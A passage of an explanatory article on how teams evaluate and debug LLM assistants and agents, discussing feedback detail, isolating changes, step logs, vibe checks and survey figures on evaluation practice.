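The amount of detail in feedback seems to matter more than whether it comes from a user, an expert or an LLM judge. An expert who only writes "fail" leaves the team with much the same problem as a thumbs-down. This fits the experiments in which models repaired more answers when given a full correction than when told only that something was wrong.

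Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning evaluation from the start by writing down, for each component, the most likely failure, how to detect it and what the team could adjust. They also recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect of each change. If the shop switches models, rewrites its prompt and replaces its policy search in the same week, any of the three could cause a fall in the pass rate. Undoing the changes one by one takes more test runs but will often identify the cause, although it can mislead if two of the changes cause a problem only in combination. This advice comes from what teams said had worked for them, and nobody has tested it in a controlled comparison.

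Detailed logs can help with the second cause. In LangChain's survey, 62% of organisations could inspect each step an agent took, as could 71.5% of those with agents in production. For the blender complaint, such a log would show whether the assistant never found the one-year rule, which points to a fault in the search, or found it and did not apply it, which points to a fault in the prompt or the model. Logs help much less with a complaint about a patronising tone.

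Without a diagnosis, a team may change whatever is easiest. Notion reports that 80% of respondents used prompting to adapt a model's behaviour. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* takes this to mean that most people respond to eval results by rewriting their prompts. The survey question was about techniques in general, so the figure doesn't establish how people respond to eval results. If most do rewrite their prompts, some are probably trying to fix faults in their search systems that way.

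Van der Maden and colleagues also argue that vibe checks may be a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams do them more systematically instead of trying to replace them. That is fair for early exploration, when nobody yet knows what to measure. Relying on vibe checks for longer is risky, since the patronising chatbot had seemed fine to the people who built it.

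### Why the most common method may not be the best

Teams often choose a method because it is convenient. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study chose the F₁ score, which combines two kinds of error, because a single number was easiest for coworkers to understand. Another said that learning a new evaluation framework was often not worth the effort. Reading ten conversations requires no preparation, which helps explain why human review is so common. An LLM judge takes less work for each additional reply, but someone first has to write its prompt and check its verdicts. A shop with 30 conversations a week could sensibly keep reading them even if a judge would be slightly more accurate.

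The stage and type of product matter too. In LangChain's survey, 37.3% of all organisations evaluated live use, compared with 44.8% of those with agents in production. About half of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey served a company's own employees, who are easier to recruit as reviewers than customers are.

Pan and colleagues also found that human review was more common for deployed agents than in their full sample, which included prototypes and research projects. Human review may have helped those agents reach production, but it is just as possible that teams start reviewing more carefully once real people depend on the product. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations. Pan and colleagues also caution against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

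To compare effectiveness, a survey would at least have to ask which signal led to each team's last successful change, and how the team knew the change had worked. None of these surveys reports that. A team that ticks "LLM judge" may also be using a judge that doesn't work. Meta's judge, for example, was no better than chance at spotting model failures when first audited, but it would still have counted as adopted.
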